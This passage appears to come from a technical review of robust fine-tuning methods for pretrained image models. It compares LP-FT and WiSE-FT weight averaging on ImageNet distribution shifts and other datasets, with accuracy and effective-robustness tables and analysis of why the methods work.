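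*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports the reverse of the ordering the theory predicts. Across seven fine-tuning strategies and six training domains, linear probing had the lowest OOD robustness, at 61%, and full fine-tuning had the highest, at 73%. The theorem allows this when the pretrained features are not good enough for the task or the shift is small. Nobody can compute ε for a real network, because the ideal encoder is unknown, so practitioners cannot use the theory alone to predict which method will do better on a new task.

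## Experiments that train the last layer first (LP-FT)

LP-FT first trains a linear head on frozen features, then fine-tunes the whole network starting from that head. If fine-tuning harms OOD accuracy by distorting features, starting from a good head should reduce the harm. In experiments by Kumar and colleagues, LP-FT had the highest average accuracy on both ID and OOD data. On drawings and deliberately difficult photographs, it did far better than fine-tuning from a random head, but on ImageNetV2 it kept almost none of CLIP's effective robustness.

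### The procedure and the comparison

LP-FT has three steps:

1. Freeze the pretrained encoder and train a new head on the labelled examples.
2. Use this head, instead of a random one, as the starting head for fine-tuning.
3. Unfreeze the encoder and train all the weights on the same examples.

People had occasionally used this as a fine-tuning heuristic before, but according to Kumar and colleagues, not to improve OOD accuracy.

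They compared LP-FT with linear probing and end-to-end fine-tuning on six datasets with ten distribution shifts: ImageNet, CIFAR-10, FMoW (satellite photographs), DomainNet, Living-17 and Entity-30. In DomainNet, the training images are sketches and the OOD images are photographs, paintings and clip art. In Living-17 and Entity-30, the training and OOD images share the same broad classes but show different subtypes. For example, the training images for "bear" in Living-17 show black bears and sloth bears, and the OOD images show brown bears and polar bears.

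The ImageNet experiments used CLIP ViT-B/16. The others used a ResNet-50, usually pretrained with MoCo-v2, a contrastive method that learns from unlabeled images. Kumar and colleagues chose learning rates and stopping points by ID accuracy alone. On ImageNet, they also matched the amount of training by giving fine-tuning ten epochs and LP-FT five epochs of probing followed by five of fine-tuning.

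In the ImageNet comparison, fine-tuning and LP-FT also differed in data augmentation and learning rate. Fine-tuning used random crops and flips, while LP-FT did not. This probably doesn't explain LP-FT's advantage, because fine-tuning without augmentation gave lower accuracy on both ID and OOD data. Fine-tuning used learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.001, and the second stage of LP-FT used rates ten times lower. Wortsman and colleagues found that the learning rate alone can change CLIP's OOD accuracy by several points, so smaller updates may account for some of LP-FT's gain, although Kumar and colleagues report that their comparisons were not particularly sensitive to the learning rate.

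### Accuracy on ten distribution shifts

Average ID accuracy was 82.9% for linear probing, 85.1% for fine-tuning and 85.7% for LP-FT. The table gives OOD accuracy in percent.

| OOD test set | Linear probing | End-to-end fine-tuning | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 69.7 | 71.5 | 71.6 |
| ImageNet-R | 70.6 | 52.4 | 72.9 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 46.4 | 40.5 | 48.4 |
| ImageNet-A | 45.7 | 27.8 | 49.1 |
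| STL-10 (trained on CIFAR-10) | 85.1 | 82.4 | 90.7 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 82.7 | 92.3 | 93.5 |
| Living-17 | 82.2 | 77.8 | 82.6 |
| Entity-30 | 63.2 | 60.7 | 62.3 |
| DomainNet | 79.7 | 55.5 | 80.7 |
| FMoW | 36.6 | 32.0 | 36.8 |
| Mean | 66.2 | 59.3 | 68.9 |

LP-FT beat fine-tuning on every test set, though only barely on ImageNetV2. ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and DomainNet accounted for 70% of the average improvement.

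LP-FT's gain over linear probing was smaller, averaging 2.7 points. The gain was 5.6 points on STL-10 and 10.8 on CIFAR-10.1, but averaged only 1.3 across the other eight sets. On Entity-30, LP-FT was slightly less accurate than linear probing, though the difference is within the uncertainty of three runs.

LP-FT has the higher average ID accuracy only because of DomainNet, where fine-tuning did poorly even on new sketches (84.5%, against 91.6% for LP-FT). Without that dataset, fine-tuning would average 85.2% and LP-FT 84.5%, mainly because fine-tuning did better on FMoW.

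In these CIFAR-10 experiments, LP-FT averaged 92.1% over STL-10 and CIFAR-10.1, compared with 87.4% for fine-tuning. But in later experiments by Trivedi and colleagues, LP-FT did slightly worse than fine-tuning on the same two test sets.

### How much effective robustness remains

Kumar and colleagues report accuracies but not effective robustness. The next table adds it for the two remade test sets, calculated using the logit fits from Andreassen and colleagues. Accuracies are in percent and effective robustness is in percentage points.

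| Test set | Method | ID accuracy | Expected OOD accuracy | Measured OOD accuracy | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | Linear probing | 79.7 | 68.4 | 69.7 | +1.3 |
| ImageNetV2 | End-to-end fine-tuning | 81.7 | 70.9 | 71.5 | +0.6 |
| ImageNetV2 | LP-FT | 81.7 | 70.9 | 71.6 | +0.7 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | Linear probing | 91.8 | 82.3 | 82.7 | +0.4 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | End-to-end fine-tuning | 97.3 | 92.5 | 92.3 | −0.2 |
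| CIFAR-10.1 | LP-FT | 97.5 | 92.9 | 93.5 | +0.6 |

LP-FT is above the trend on both test sets, but by less than the sampling error of about 1 point. Zero-shot CLIP ViT-B/16 has an effective robustness of 6.5 points on ImageNetV2, so LP-FT kept about a tenth of it.

Most of the loss in effective robustness probably happens in the first stage. Linear probing alone reduces effective robustness from 6.5 points to 1.3, which leaves little for the second stage to preserve. Because linear probing doesn't change the encoder, a method designed to prevent feature distortion cannot prevent this part of the loss.

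LP-FT does better than fine-tuning on the larger shifts. Both had 81.7% accuracy on ImageNet, so any baseline that uses this accuracy predicts the same OOD accuracy for both. The difference in their effective robustness is therefore the difference in their OOD accuracy, which is 20.5 points on ImageNet-R, 7.9 on ImageNet-Sketch and 21.3 on ImageNet-A.

LP-FT does better than fine-tuning in that comparison, but it may not be above the trend. Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, fitted a trend to mean accuracy over the five ImageNet shifts, using models pretrained only on ImageNet. Zero-shot CLIP ViT-B/16 was 30.3 points above this trend and LP-FT was 19.6 points above it. By this estimate, LP-FT keeps about two thirds of the zero-shot model's lead over the trend on average, although it loses nearly all of that lead on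 ImageNetV2. The estimate is rough because Singh and colleagues took LP-FT's accuracy from published results, and Kumar and colleagues had not tested ObjectNet, one of the five sets.

Kumar and colleagues argue that LP-FT seems to have higher effective robustness than fine-tuning. In their clearest example, an LP-FT checkpoint and a fine-tuned checkpoint both score 97.2% on CIFAR-10, but the LP-FT checkpoint scores 90.2% on STL-10 and the fine-tuned one scores 81.8%.

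### Did the features change less?

To test the proposed mechanism, Kumar and colleagues measured the Euclidean distance between each image's feature vectors before and after training. The table shows the average distances, multiplied by 100.

| Dataset | Fine-tuning, ID images | Fine-tuning, OOD images | LP-FT, ID images | LP-FT, OOD images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-30 | 3.05 | 2.60 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
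| Living-17 | 1.88 | 1.67 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| DomainNet | 207.6 | 160.0 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| FMoW | 4.87 | 5.62 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

As the theory predicts, features moved far less with LP-FT. Kumar and colleagues summarise the reduction as 10 to 100 times, though for ID images it ranges from about 9 times on FMoW to about 1,100 times on DomainNet.

The theory also predicts that fine-tuning moves the features of ID images more than those of OOD images. This held on every dataset except FMoW, but the features of OOD images still moved at least 77% as far as those of ID images. In the linear model, by contrast, features in unseen directions do not move at all. On FMoW, the features of OOD images moved further than those of ID images, yet fine-tuning still had lower OOD accuracy than linear probing. The uneven movement central to the theory is therefore much weaker in practice, and may not be what lowers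 OOD accuracy on every dataset.

How far the features move is also an imperfect measure of how much a network has learned. On CIFAR-10, LP-FT moved the ID features about 30 times less than fine-tuning did, but still raised accuracy from 91.8% for linear probing to 97.5%. The large head weights that Tomihari and Sato found after probing could explain why such a small movement was enough.

On Living-17, other ways of protecting the features recovered part of the OOD accuracy lost in fine-tuning. Accuracy was 77.7% with ordinary fine-tuning, 80.4% when the head's learning rate was ten times the encoder's, and 80.0% with a penalty for moving the encoder's weights. LP-FT reached 82.6%. These results support the idea that letting the head adapt before the encoder changes much helps.

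### Weaker features and smaller shifts

According to the theory, linear probing has the advantage only when the pretrained features are good and the shift is large. Kumar and colleagues tested the first condition by replacing MoCo-v2 with a MoCo-v1 encoder that was 10% less accurate on ImageNet. With MoCo-v1, fine-tuning reached 71% OOD accuracy on Living-17 and linear probing reached 66%, whereas linear probing had done better with MoCo-v2.

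CIFAR-10.1 is a test of the second condition because it closely replicates CIFAR-10. Fine-tuning beat linear probing by 9.6 points on this dataset, and LP-FT did slightly better than both. Training the last layer first can therefore help even when keeping the features frozen throughout is a poor choice.

More recent evidence suggests that freezing the features is often a poor choice. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, linear probing had the lowest OOD accuracy, and the other strategies scored similarly to one another. OOD accuracy was also lower after fine-tuning on photographs (64%), the domain closest to the pretraining data, than after fine-tuning on infographics (73%) or quick drawings (72%). These results are only indirect evidence about LP-FT, but they suggest that letting the encoder adapt can matter more than limiting how much it changes.

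### When CLIP already has a head

Kumar and colleagues compared LP-FT with fine-tuning from a random head. CLIP can start from its zero-shot head, which is already good on ImageNet, so the theory gives less reason to expect training the head first to help.

Results from the two groups suggest that the zero-shot head provides some of the same protection. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 from that head and got 81.3% on ImageNet and a mean of 53.8% over the five shifted sets. Kumar and colleagues tested four of those sets, leaving out ObjectNet. On these four, the model fine-tuned from the zero-shot head almost certainly did better than the one with a random head but worse than LP-FT. To do as badly as the random-head model, it would need about 77% on ObjectNet, where even the larger CLIP model in the worked example scored only 69.1% before fine-tuning. To match LP-FT, its ObjectNet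 accuracy would have to be just 27%, which is implausibly low.

So LP-FT still has higher OOD accuracy, with slightly higher ImageNet accuracy. But the two groups trained their models differently, so the difference may not come from the head. A fair test would require fine-tuning the same model from each head with the same range of learning rates.

Singh and colleagues came closer to such a test on Camelyon17, the tumour dataset. After training on all the images, CLIP had an OOD accuracy of 94.3% with fine-tuning from the zero-shot head and 87.7% with LP-FT. The difference is uncertain because LP-FT's accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.7 points across its two runs.

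The quality of the starting head does not easily explain this result. Zero-shot CLIP scores 50.5% on ID images from Camelyon17, about the same as guessing between two classes. Fine-tuning from the zero-shot head still did better than fine-tuning from a probed head, which should have been a much better start.

LP-FT does not always beat linear probing on OOD data, even when it starts from a random head. With CLIP ViT-B/16 on Living-17, Kumar and colleagues measured OOD accuracies of 87.6% for linear probing, 86.1% for LP-FT and 81.5% for fine-tuning. When they used OOD images to choose the stopping point, LP-FT and linear probing were statistically tied. As with ordinary fine-tuning, ID accuracy did not reliably indicate when to stop.

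### Training with few labelled images

Probing is less useful when there are too few examples to find a good head. Singh and colleagues tested LP-FT on ImageNet with 1, 5 and about 13 labelled images per class. The table shows their results for CLIP ViT-B/16. The OOD accuracies are means over the shifted sets, calculated from the paper's relative robustness values. The ImageNet accuracies for LP-FT are estimates from the paper's baseline fit.

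| Training | ImageNet accuracy | Mean OOD accuracy | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 68% | 57.4% | 30.3 |
| LP-FT, 1 image per class | 31% | 23.2% | 13.9 |
| LP-FT, 5 images per class | 60% | 39.7% | 17.8 |
| LP-FT, about 13 images per class | 69% | 44.7% | 17.1 |
| LP-FT, all images | 82% | 60.3% | 19.6 |

With one image per class, LP-FT lowered CLIP's OOD accuracy by 34 points. It replaced a head built from text descriptions of every class with one learned from a single photograph of each. The resulting model was still 13.9 points above the trend, so a model can have positive effective robustness even after a large loss of OOD accuracy.

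When trained on about 13 images per class, the LP-FT model roughly matched the zero-shot model on ImageNet but was 12.7 points less accurate on the shifted test sets. Higher ImageNet accuracy therefore cannot explain this loss of effective robustness.

An encoder without a zero-shot head has less effective robustness to lose. For MSN, which learns from unlabelled ImageNet images, LP-FT raised mean OOD accuracy by 1.8 to 2.7 points over a classifier trained on frozen features. Its effective robustness was 3.7 points with one image per class, but close to zero with 5 or 13.

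On iWildCam, where zero-shot CLIP recognises few of the animals, LP-FT raised OOD accuracy, measured on unfamiliar camera traps, from 16.8% for the zero-shot model to 19.9% with 1% of the training images and 33.9% with all of them. But effective robustness fell from 8.5 points to 3.6 and then to −3.6.

The low-shot results on Camelyon17 are harder to interpret. LP-FT's ID accuracy with CLIP fell from 87.6% to 76.1% as the number of training images rose from 3,000 to 30,000. More training images should not lower accuracy, so the training settings may have been unsuitable. Fine-tuning from the zero-shot head averaged 87.7% on OOD images across the three training sizes, compared with 76.2% for LP-FT, but the settings may explain part of that difference.

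## Experiments that average pretrained and fine-tuned weights (WiSE-FT)

Fine-tuned CLIP is more accurate than zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet but less accurate on unfamiliar kinds of images. WiSE-FT (weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning) combines the two models by averaging their weights. Wortsman and colleagues found that the averaged model can beat both originals on ImageNet and on all five shifted test sets, but on ImageNetV2 it keeps only about a third of zero-shot CLIP's effective robustness.

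### Averaging the weights

The method has two steps:

1. Fine-tune the zero-shot model as usual, starting from its zero-shot head. Call the weights θ₀ before fine-tuning and θ₁ after it.
2. Replace every weight with a weighted average of its two values, θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁.

The mixing coefficient α is the fine-tuned model's share of the average, so α = 0 gives the zero-shot model and α = 1 gives the fine-tuned one. Changing α requires no further training. The averaged model is a single network of the original size, so running it takes no extra compute.

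If fine-tuning changed only the head W and left the encoder weights V alone, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' class scores:

g(x, V)ᵀ[(1 − α)W₀ + αW₁] = (1 − α) · g(x, V)ᵀW₀ + α · g(x, V)ᵀW₁

Averaging the outputs of several models is an old technique called ensembling, and it usually gives higher accuracy than any single model.

The equality no longer holds after end-to-end fine-tuning, because a deep network's output is not a linear function of its encoder weights. If two good networks were trained from different random weights, for example, averaging their weights typically produces a network that does no better than an untrained one.

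### Accuracy on ImageNet and its shifted test sets

The table shows accuracy in percent for CLIP ViT-L/14@336px, the model from the worked example. Both averaged models use α = 0.5.

| Test set | Zero-shot | End-to-end fine-tuning | Averaged, end-to-end | Averaged, head only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6 | 86.2 | 86.8 | 83.7 |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.5 | 76.8 | 79.5 | 76.3 |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0 | 79.8 | 89.4 | 89.6 |
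| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.9 | 57.9 | 64.7 | 63.0 |
| ObjectNet | 69.1 | 63.3 | 71.1 | 70.7 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7 | 65.4 | 79.9 | 79.7 |
| Mean of the five shifted sets | 73.4 | 68.6 | 76.9 | 75.9 |

Averaging the zero-shot weights with the end-to-end fine-tuned weights produces a model that is more accurate than either original on every test set. Its mean OOD accuracy is 8.3 points higher than the fine-tuned model's and 3.5 points higher than the zero-shot model's. It also beats the fine-tuned model by 0.6 points on ImageNet, which is surprising because ordinary fine-tuning optimises directly for ImageNet accuracy.

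Compared with linear probing, averaging only the heads lowers ImageNet accuracy from 85.2% to 83.7% but raises mean OOD accuracy from 72.6% to 75.9%. Linear probing never changes the encoder, so WiSE-FT must do more than undo feature distortion.

### How much effective robustness remains

OOD accuracy peaks partway between the two models, but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 falls continuously from the pretrained model to the fine-tuned one. The next table shows results for the same CLIP model from zero-shot to fully fine-tuned. The expected accuracy comes from the logit fit of Andreassen and colleagues.

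| α | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Expected ImageNetV2 | Effective robustness | Mean of the five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.6 | 70.5 | 64.7 | +5.8 | 73.4 |
| 0.1 | 80.4 | 74.2 | 69.3 | +4.9 | 75.5 |
| 0.2 | 83.2 | 76.5 | 72.8 | +3.7 | 76.7 |
| 0.3 | 85.1 | 78.3 | 75.4 | +2.9 | 77.3 |
| 0.4 | 86.2 | 79.2 | 76.9 | +2.3 | 77.3 |
| 0.5 | 86.8 | 79.5 | 77.7 | +1.8 | 76.9 |
| 0.7 | 87.1 | 79.1 | 78.1 | +1.0 | 74.9 |
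| 1 | 86.2 | 76.8 | 76.9 | −0.1 | 68.6 |

At α = 0.5, the surplus is 1.8 points, or 31% of the zero-shot model's 5.8. Sampling error on 10,000 images is about 0.8 points either way, so the remaining surplus is probably real. Part of the drop is due to the ceiling on accuracy, since the surplus measured in logits falls from 0.27 to 0.11, which leaves about 40%.

The choice of baseline matters more for the averaged model than for the fine-tuned model. Using the straight-line fit to raw percentages would give the averaged model a surplus of 3.3 points, more than half of the zero-shot model's 5.7.

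One comparison avoids the baseline altogether. At α = 0.4, the averaged model has exactly the same ImageNet accuracy as the fine-tuned model, 86.2%. As in the comparison of LP-FT with fine-tuning, the difference in their OOD accuracy is therefore also the difference in their effective robustness:

| Test set | Fine-tuned | Averaged, α = 0.4 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 76.8 | 79.2 | +2.4 |
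| ImageNet-R | 79.8 | 89.9 | +10.1 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 57.9 | 65.0 | +7.1 |
| ObjectNet | 63.3 | 71.9 | +8.6 |
| ImageNet-A | 65.4 | 80.7 | +15.3 |

This is only approximate for ImageNet-R, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, because ID accuracy for each should be measured only on the classes it shares with ImageNet. Averaging still clearly recovers far more on these three sets and on sketches than on ImageNetV2.

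By a rough estimate for the smaller CLIP ViT-B/16, WiSE-FT keeps on average nearly three quarters of zero-shot CLIP's effective robustness across all five shifted sets, compared with about 30% on ImageNetV2 alone. The trend that Singh and colleagues fitted to mean OOD accuracy predicts roughly 41% for an ordinary model with about 82% on ImageNet. WiSE-FT with α = 0.5 scores 81.7% on ImageNet and 63.0% on the shifted sets, about 22 points above that trend, while zero-shot CLIP is 30.3 points above it.

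LP-FT also reached 81.7% on ImageNet with this model, which makes it a convenient comparison. WiSE-FT is more accurate on all four shifted sets for which LP-FT results exist, by 1.2 points on ImageNetV2, 5.8 on ImageNet-R, 5.5 on ImageNet-Sketch and 3.1 on ImageNet-A. Different groups trained the two models, so differences in other training settings may explain some of these gaps.

### Other pretrained models

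WiSE-FT also works with models trained on other data or without captions. The table gives results for α = 0.5. The last column shows effective robustness on ImageNetV2 before fine-tuning and after averaging, again calculated from the logit fit.

| Model | ImageNet, fine-tuned → averaged | Mean OOD, zero-shot | Mean OOD, fine-tuned | Mean OOD, averaged | Effective robustness, zero-shot → averaged |
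|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 81.3 → 81.7 | 58.1 | 53.8 | 63.0 | 6.5 → 1.9 |
| ALIGN | 88.2 → 86.3 | 74.6 | 75.0 | 78.4 | 5.7 → 2.2 |
| ViT-H/14 (JFT) | 85.4 → 82.9 | 65.3 | 69.8 | 72.1 | 5.7 → 3.0 |
| BASIC-M | 86.2 → 85.6 | 74.5 | 73.2 | 77.3 | 3.6 → 2.5 |
| BASIC-L | 87.5 → 87.9 | 84.1 | 76.3 | 83.4 | 4.5 → 2.4 |

The averaged models all have higher mean OOD accuracy than the fine-tuned ones, but ALIGN loses 1.9 points on ImageNet and the JFT model loses 2.5.

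After averaging, BASIC-L is the only model that is less accurate on the shifted sets than it was before fine-tuning. It loses 1.2 points on ImageNet-R, 2.6 on ImageNet-Sketch and 2.5 on ImageNet-A. Its zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was already 85.6%, only 1.9 points below its fine-tuned accuracy, so moving halfway toward the fine-tuned weights could raise its accuracy only a little and could lower it more.

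### Satellite photographs, animals, small images and video

Wortsman and colleagues also tested the large CLIP model on six shifts outside the main ImageNet group. They fine-tuned it end-to-end for all but the two video test sets, for which they trained only the head. The figures are accuracies in percent, except for iWildCam's, which are F1 scores. The last column shows results for the α that did best on each test set.

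| OOD test set | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | Averaged, α = 0.5 | Averaged, best α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 95.9 | 86.5 | 95.5 | 96.5 |
| YTBB-Robust | 95.8 | 66.5 | 89.7 | 96.0 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 92.5 | 95.9 | 97.6 | 98.0 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 88.8 | 91.3 | 93.4 | 94.4 |
| FMoW, worst region | 23.8 | 46.0 | 49.5 | 49.7 |
| iWildCam | 15.5 | 39.9 | 46.1 | 46.4 |

Averaging beat fine-tuning on all six. On the video frames, though, it mainly recovered accuracy that had been lost in training. Averaging raised accuracy on YTBB-Robust by 23.2 points, but the averaged model was still 6.1 points less accurate than the zero-shot model, so leaving the head untrained would have been better for those frames.

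Zero-shot CLIP is poor at both the satellite task (FMoW) and the wildlife task (iWildCam), yet averaging its weights equally with those of the fine-tuned model improved on the fine-tuned model. In-distribution performance barely changed on FMoW, from 73.3% to 73.0%, and rose from 52.1% to 55.8% on iWildCam. The pretrained model therefore does not have to be good at a task to be useful in the average.

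Averaging raised accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 by 1.7 points but produced no measurable effective robustness. The averaged model scores 99.3% on CIFAR-10. From that score, the logit fit predicts 97.5% on CIFAR-10.1, and the model scores 97.6%.

### Why averaging can beat both models

Combining two models helps most when they make different mistakes. Andreassen and colleagues had already suggested that effectively robust models would be valuable in ensembles for this reason. Wortsman and colleagues compared zero-shot CLIP with a version whose head they had trained on ImageNet, measuring how often exactly one of the two was right. For reference, they made the same comparison between two heads trained on different random halves of ImageNet. The zero-shot and trained models differed more by this measure than the two heads did, both on ImageNet and on the shifted datasets.

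Different mistakes are not enough, because the average also has to side with the right model. That depends on the margin, the gap between a model's highest and second-highest class scores. Some made-up scores show how this works:

| Image | Zero-shot scores | Fine-tuned scores | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing of a lemon | lemon 6, ball 3 | lemon 4, ball 5 | lemon 5, ball 4 |
| Photograph of a Norwich terrier | Norwich 4, Norfolk 5 | Norwich 8, Norfolk 4 | Norwich 6, Norfolk 4.5 |
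| Unusual photograph of a lemon | lemon 4, ball 5, orange 1 | lemon 4, ball 1, orange 5 | lemon 4, ball 3, orange 3 |

In the first two rows, one model is right by a wide margin and the other is wrong by a narrow margin, so the average is right. In the last row, both models are wrong, but they rank different wrong answers first and the same answer second.

The measured margins fit this account. On average, the zero-shot model had the larger margin on the shifted sets, and the trained head had the larger margin on ImageNet. When their predictions differed on shifted images, the weight-averaged model matched the zero-shot model more often than the trained head. ImageNetV2 was the exception among the five shifted sets, which may help explain why so little of the surplus remains there.

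The scores are averaged directly, so a model whose scores are all twice as large has twice the influence. For ALIGN, Wortsman and colleagues therefore rescaled the zero-shot model's scores before averaging and chose the scale using ImageNet training images.

The evidence on margins comes from models that share an encoder. The margins are also averaged over whole test sets, so they do not show that the model that classifies a particular image correctly has the larger margin on that image.

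A further experiment suggests that differences in predictions matter more than shared weights. Wortsman and colleagues averaged the outputs of zero-shot CLIP with those of an EfficientNet-B6, a convolutional network trained separately by a different group. The EfficientNet alone scored 86.5% on ImageNet and 62.3% on the shifted sets, while an equally weighted average of the two models' outputs scored 86.2% and 75.9%. At α = 0.4, WiSE-FT reaches the same ImageNet accuracy as this ensemble and 77.3% on the shifted sets. Combining CLIP with an unrelated network therefore works nearly as well, though running two networks takes more compute than running one.

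### Linear mode connectivity

The account above covers averaged outputs. It doesn't explain why averaging every weight in a deep network gives a working network at all.

The relevant property is linear mode connectivity, which two trained networks have if error stays low at every point on the straight line between their weights. Jonathan Frankle and colleagues described it in 2020 for networks that share the early part of their training. That same year, Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues found it in pairs of networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights. One way to picture this is that fine-tuning stays inside a single basin, a region of weights where the loss is low.

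WiSE-FT draws its line between the pretrained weights and the fine-tuned ones, and the two ends can have very different accuracies. Wortsman and colleagues therefore used a looser condition:

acc(θ) ≥ (1 − α) · acc(θ₀) + α · acc(θ₁)

The right-hand side is the accuracy of a mixed classifier that picks the fine-tuned model with probability α. For CLIP ViT-L/14@336px at α = 0.5, this classifier would reach 81.4% on ImageNet and 71.0% on the shifted sets, while the averaged weights reach 86.8% and 76.9%. The condition held for every α tested, on ImageNet and on all five shifted sets.

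Averaging weights can also approximate averaging outputs. Suppose the network's output along the line is a linear function of its weights, with gradient ∇f(θ₀) at the start. Then

f(θ) = f(θ₀) + α∇f(θ₀)ᵀ(θ₁ − θ₀) = (1 − α)f(θ₀) + αf(θ₁),

which is exactly the average of the two outputs. This is the same tangent-kernel approximation that Tomihari and Sato used to analyse LP-FT. In the CLIP experiments, averaging weights and averaging outputs gave different results, but both improved the trade-off between ID and OOD accuracy.

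Linear mode connectivity explains why the averaged model still works, but not why it is better. Neyshabur and colleagues conjectured that averaging moves the weights closer to the centre of the loss basin. Wortsman and colleagues leave open how the shape of the loss on ImageNet relates to errors on other images.

### Comparison with other ways of staying close to the start

WiSE-FT moves the fine-tuned weights back toward their starting point. Wortsman and colleagues tested whether limiting how far the weights move during fine-tuning gives the same result. Using CLIP ViT-B/16, they varied the learning rate, the number of epochs and the stopping point. They also added a penalty, λ‖θ − θ₀‖², on the squared distance from the zero-shot weights.

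None of these settings matched the best combinations of ID and OOD accuracy that WiSE-FT reached. Even at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, which had greatly reduced OOD accuracy, averaging afterward removed the trade-off between the two. Long fine-tuning followed by averaging therefore gives a better model than short or restrained fine-tuning, and the advantage doesn't come from the distance to the pretrained weights alone.

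The one rival that kept up also averages weights. An exponential moving average keeps a running average μ of the weights during training and updates it at each step t:

μₜ = βμₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)θₜ

Here β is a decay rate just below 1. If the running average starts at the zero-shot weights, those weights make up a fraction βᵀ of the average after T steps. The rest is an average of the weights from training, so the method is equivalent to WiSE-FT with α = 1 − βᵀ, using that average in place of the fine-tuned weights.

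The effect of β therefore depends heavily on the length of training. Ten epochs on ImageNet with 512 images per step take about 25,000 steps. Over that many steps, β = 0.9999 corresponds to α = 0.92, which is close to ordinary fine-tuning, while β = 0.99999 corresponds to α = 0.22. As the equivalence suggests, changing β moved the model along roughly the same curve as changing α. Applying WiSE-FT to a moving average sometimes increased robustness further.

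Wortsman and colleagues compared WiSE-FT with more alternatives on models in which only the head was trained, which requires much less computation. One alternative, distillation, trained the head to match the zero-shot model's predictions as well as the correct labels. Penalizing the head for moving away from its zero-shot weights usually did slightly worse than distillation. Averaging the zero-shot and fine-tuned models' predicted probabilities did about as well as averaging their scores. WiSE-FT did at least as well as the alternatives, and those that matched it needed more computation.

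### Choosing the mixing coefficient

Published results for the "optimal" α can make WiSE-FT look better than it would be in use, because α is chosen separately for each test set using that test set's labels. For CLIP ViT-L/14@336px, the optimal results include 87.1% on ImageNet and 90.3% on ImageNet-R, but no single model achieves both, because the first result comes from an α of 0.6 to 0.7 and the second from an α of 0.2 to 0.3.

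Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 when nothing is known about the images the model will be used on. For the two CLIP models they checked, the best α raised mean accuracy over the five shifted sets by at most 0.5 points compared with α = 0.5, though it raised the smaller model's accuracy on ImageNet-A by 2.4 points. The recommendation works less well for BASIC-L, whose mean OOD accuracy is 83.4% at α = 0.5 and 85.0% at α = 0.1 to 0.2.

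ID accuracy alone is a poor basis for choosing α because it hardly changes over a wide range of values. The large CLIP model scores 86.8% on ImageNet at both α = 0.5 and α = 0.85, but its mean OOD accuracy drops from 76.9% to 72.3%. Picking the α with the highest ImageNet accuracy could therefore lower mean OOD accuracy by several points.

A simple alternative is to take the smallest α at which the averaged model is at least as accurate on ImageNet as the fine-tuned one. This rule needs no OOD images. The next table applies it to the published results, which cover α in steps of 0.05. The last column shows the change in ImageNetV2 accuracy compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

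| Model | α | Mean OOD, better of the two originals | Mean OOD, averaged | Change on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.50 | 58.1 | 63.0 | +1.9 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14@336px | 0.40 | 73.4 | 77.3 | +2.4 |
| ALIGN | 0.85 | 75.0 | 76.7 | +0.3 |
| ViT-H/14 (JFT) | 0.90 | 69.8 | 71.2 | +0.2 |
| BASIC-M | 0.75 | 74.5 | 76.1 | +0.8 |
| BASIC-L | 0.20 | 84.1 | 85.0 | +2.3 |

The averaged model is more accurate than both the pretrained and fine-tuned models on the shifted sets in all six cases, including BASIC-L. The rule has not been tested on other models, and it uses ImageNet test accuracy where a practitioner would have to use separate validation images.

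The values of α range from 0.20 to 0.90, so no single value suits every model. The last column also shows that averaging does not always restore effective robustness at full ImageNet accuracy. ALIGN and the JFT model gain only 0.3 and 0.2 points on ImageNetV2, which is within sampling error.

### Where averaging does not help

WiSE-FT needs a working classifier before fine-tuning begins, but most image encoders have no classification head for the new task, and averaging with a random head makes little sense. For the JFT model, Wortsman and colleagues matched 973 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes to JFT classes by hand. They found no plausible match for the other 27, so they barred every version of the model from predicting those classes and counted images from those classes as errors.

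An earlier checkpoint from fine-tuning can replace the pretrained model in the average. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) averaged early and late checkpoints of language models. This raised both the chance that a single answer to a maths problem was right and the chance that at least one of several answers was.

The fine-tuning method also matters. In *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning*, Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2023) trained CLIP on ImageNet while making its features match the pretrained model's on images in which patches from another picture covered the main object. The table compares the results for CLIP ViT-B/32, with WiSE-FT at α = 0.5.

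| Model | ImageNet | Mean of the five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 63.4 | 48.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 75.9 | 44.2 |
| WiSE-FT | 76.6 | 52.4 |
| Fine-tuning with masked images | 77.5 | 53.1 |

The masked-image model alone did slightly better than WiSE-FT, and averaging its weights with those of the zero-shot model hardly helped. Mean OOD accuracy rose only when α was close to 1, and ImageNet accuracy fell at the same time. With ordinary fine-tuning, an intermediate α usually improves both.

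Xiao and colleagues suggest that their training may move the weights out of the basin that contains the pretrained model and most fine-tuned ones, but they did not test this. Alternatively, their model may have already kept most of what the zero-shot model could contribute, since it was trained to reproduce the pretrained features. Its mistakes would then overlap more with the zero-shot model's, and averaging would correct fewer of them.

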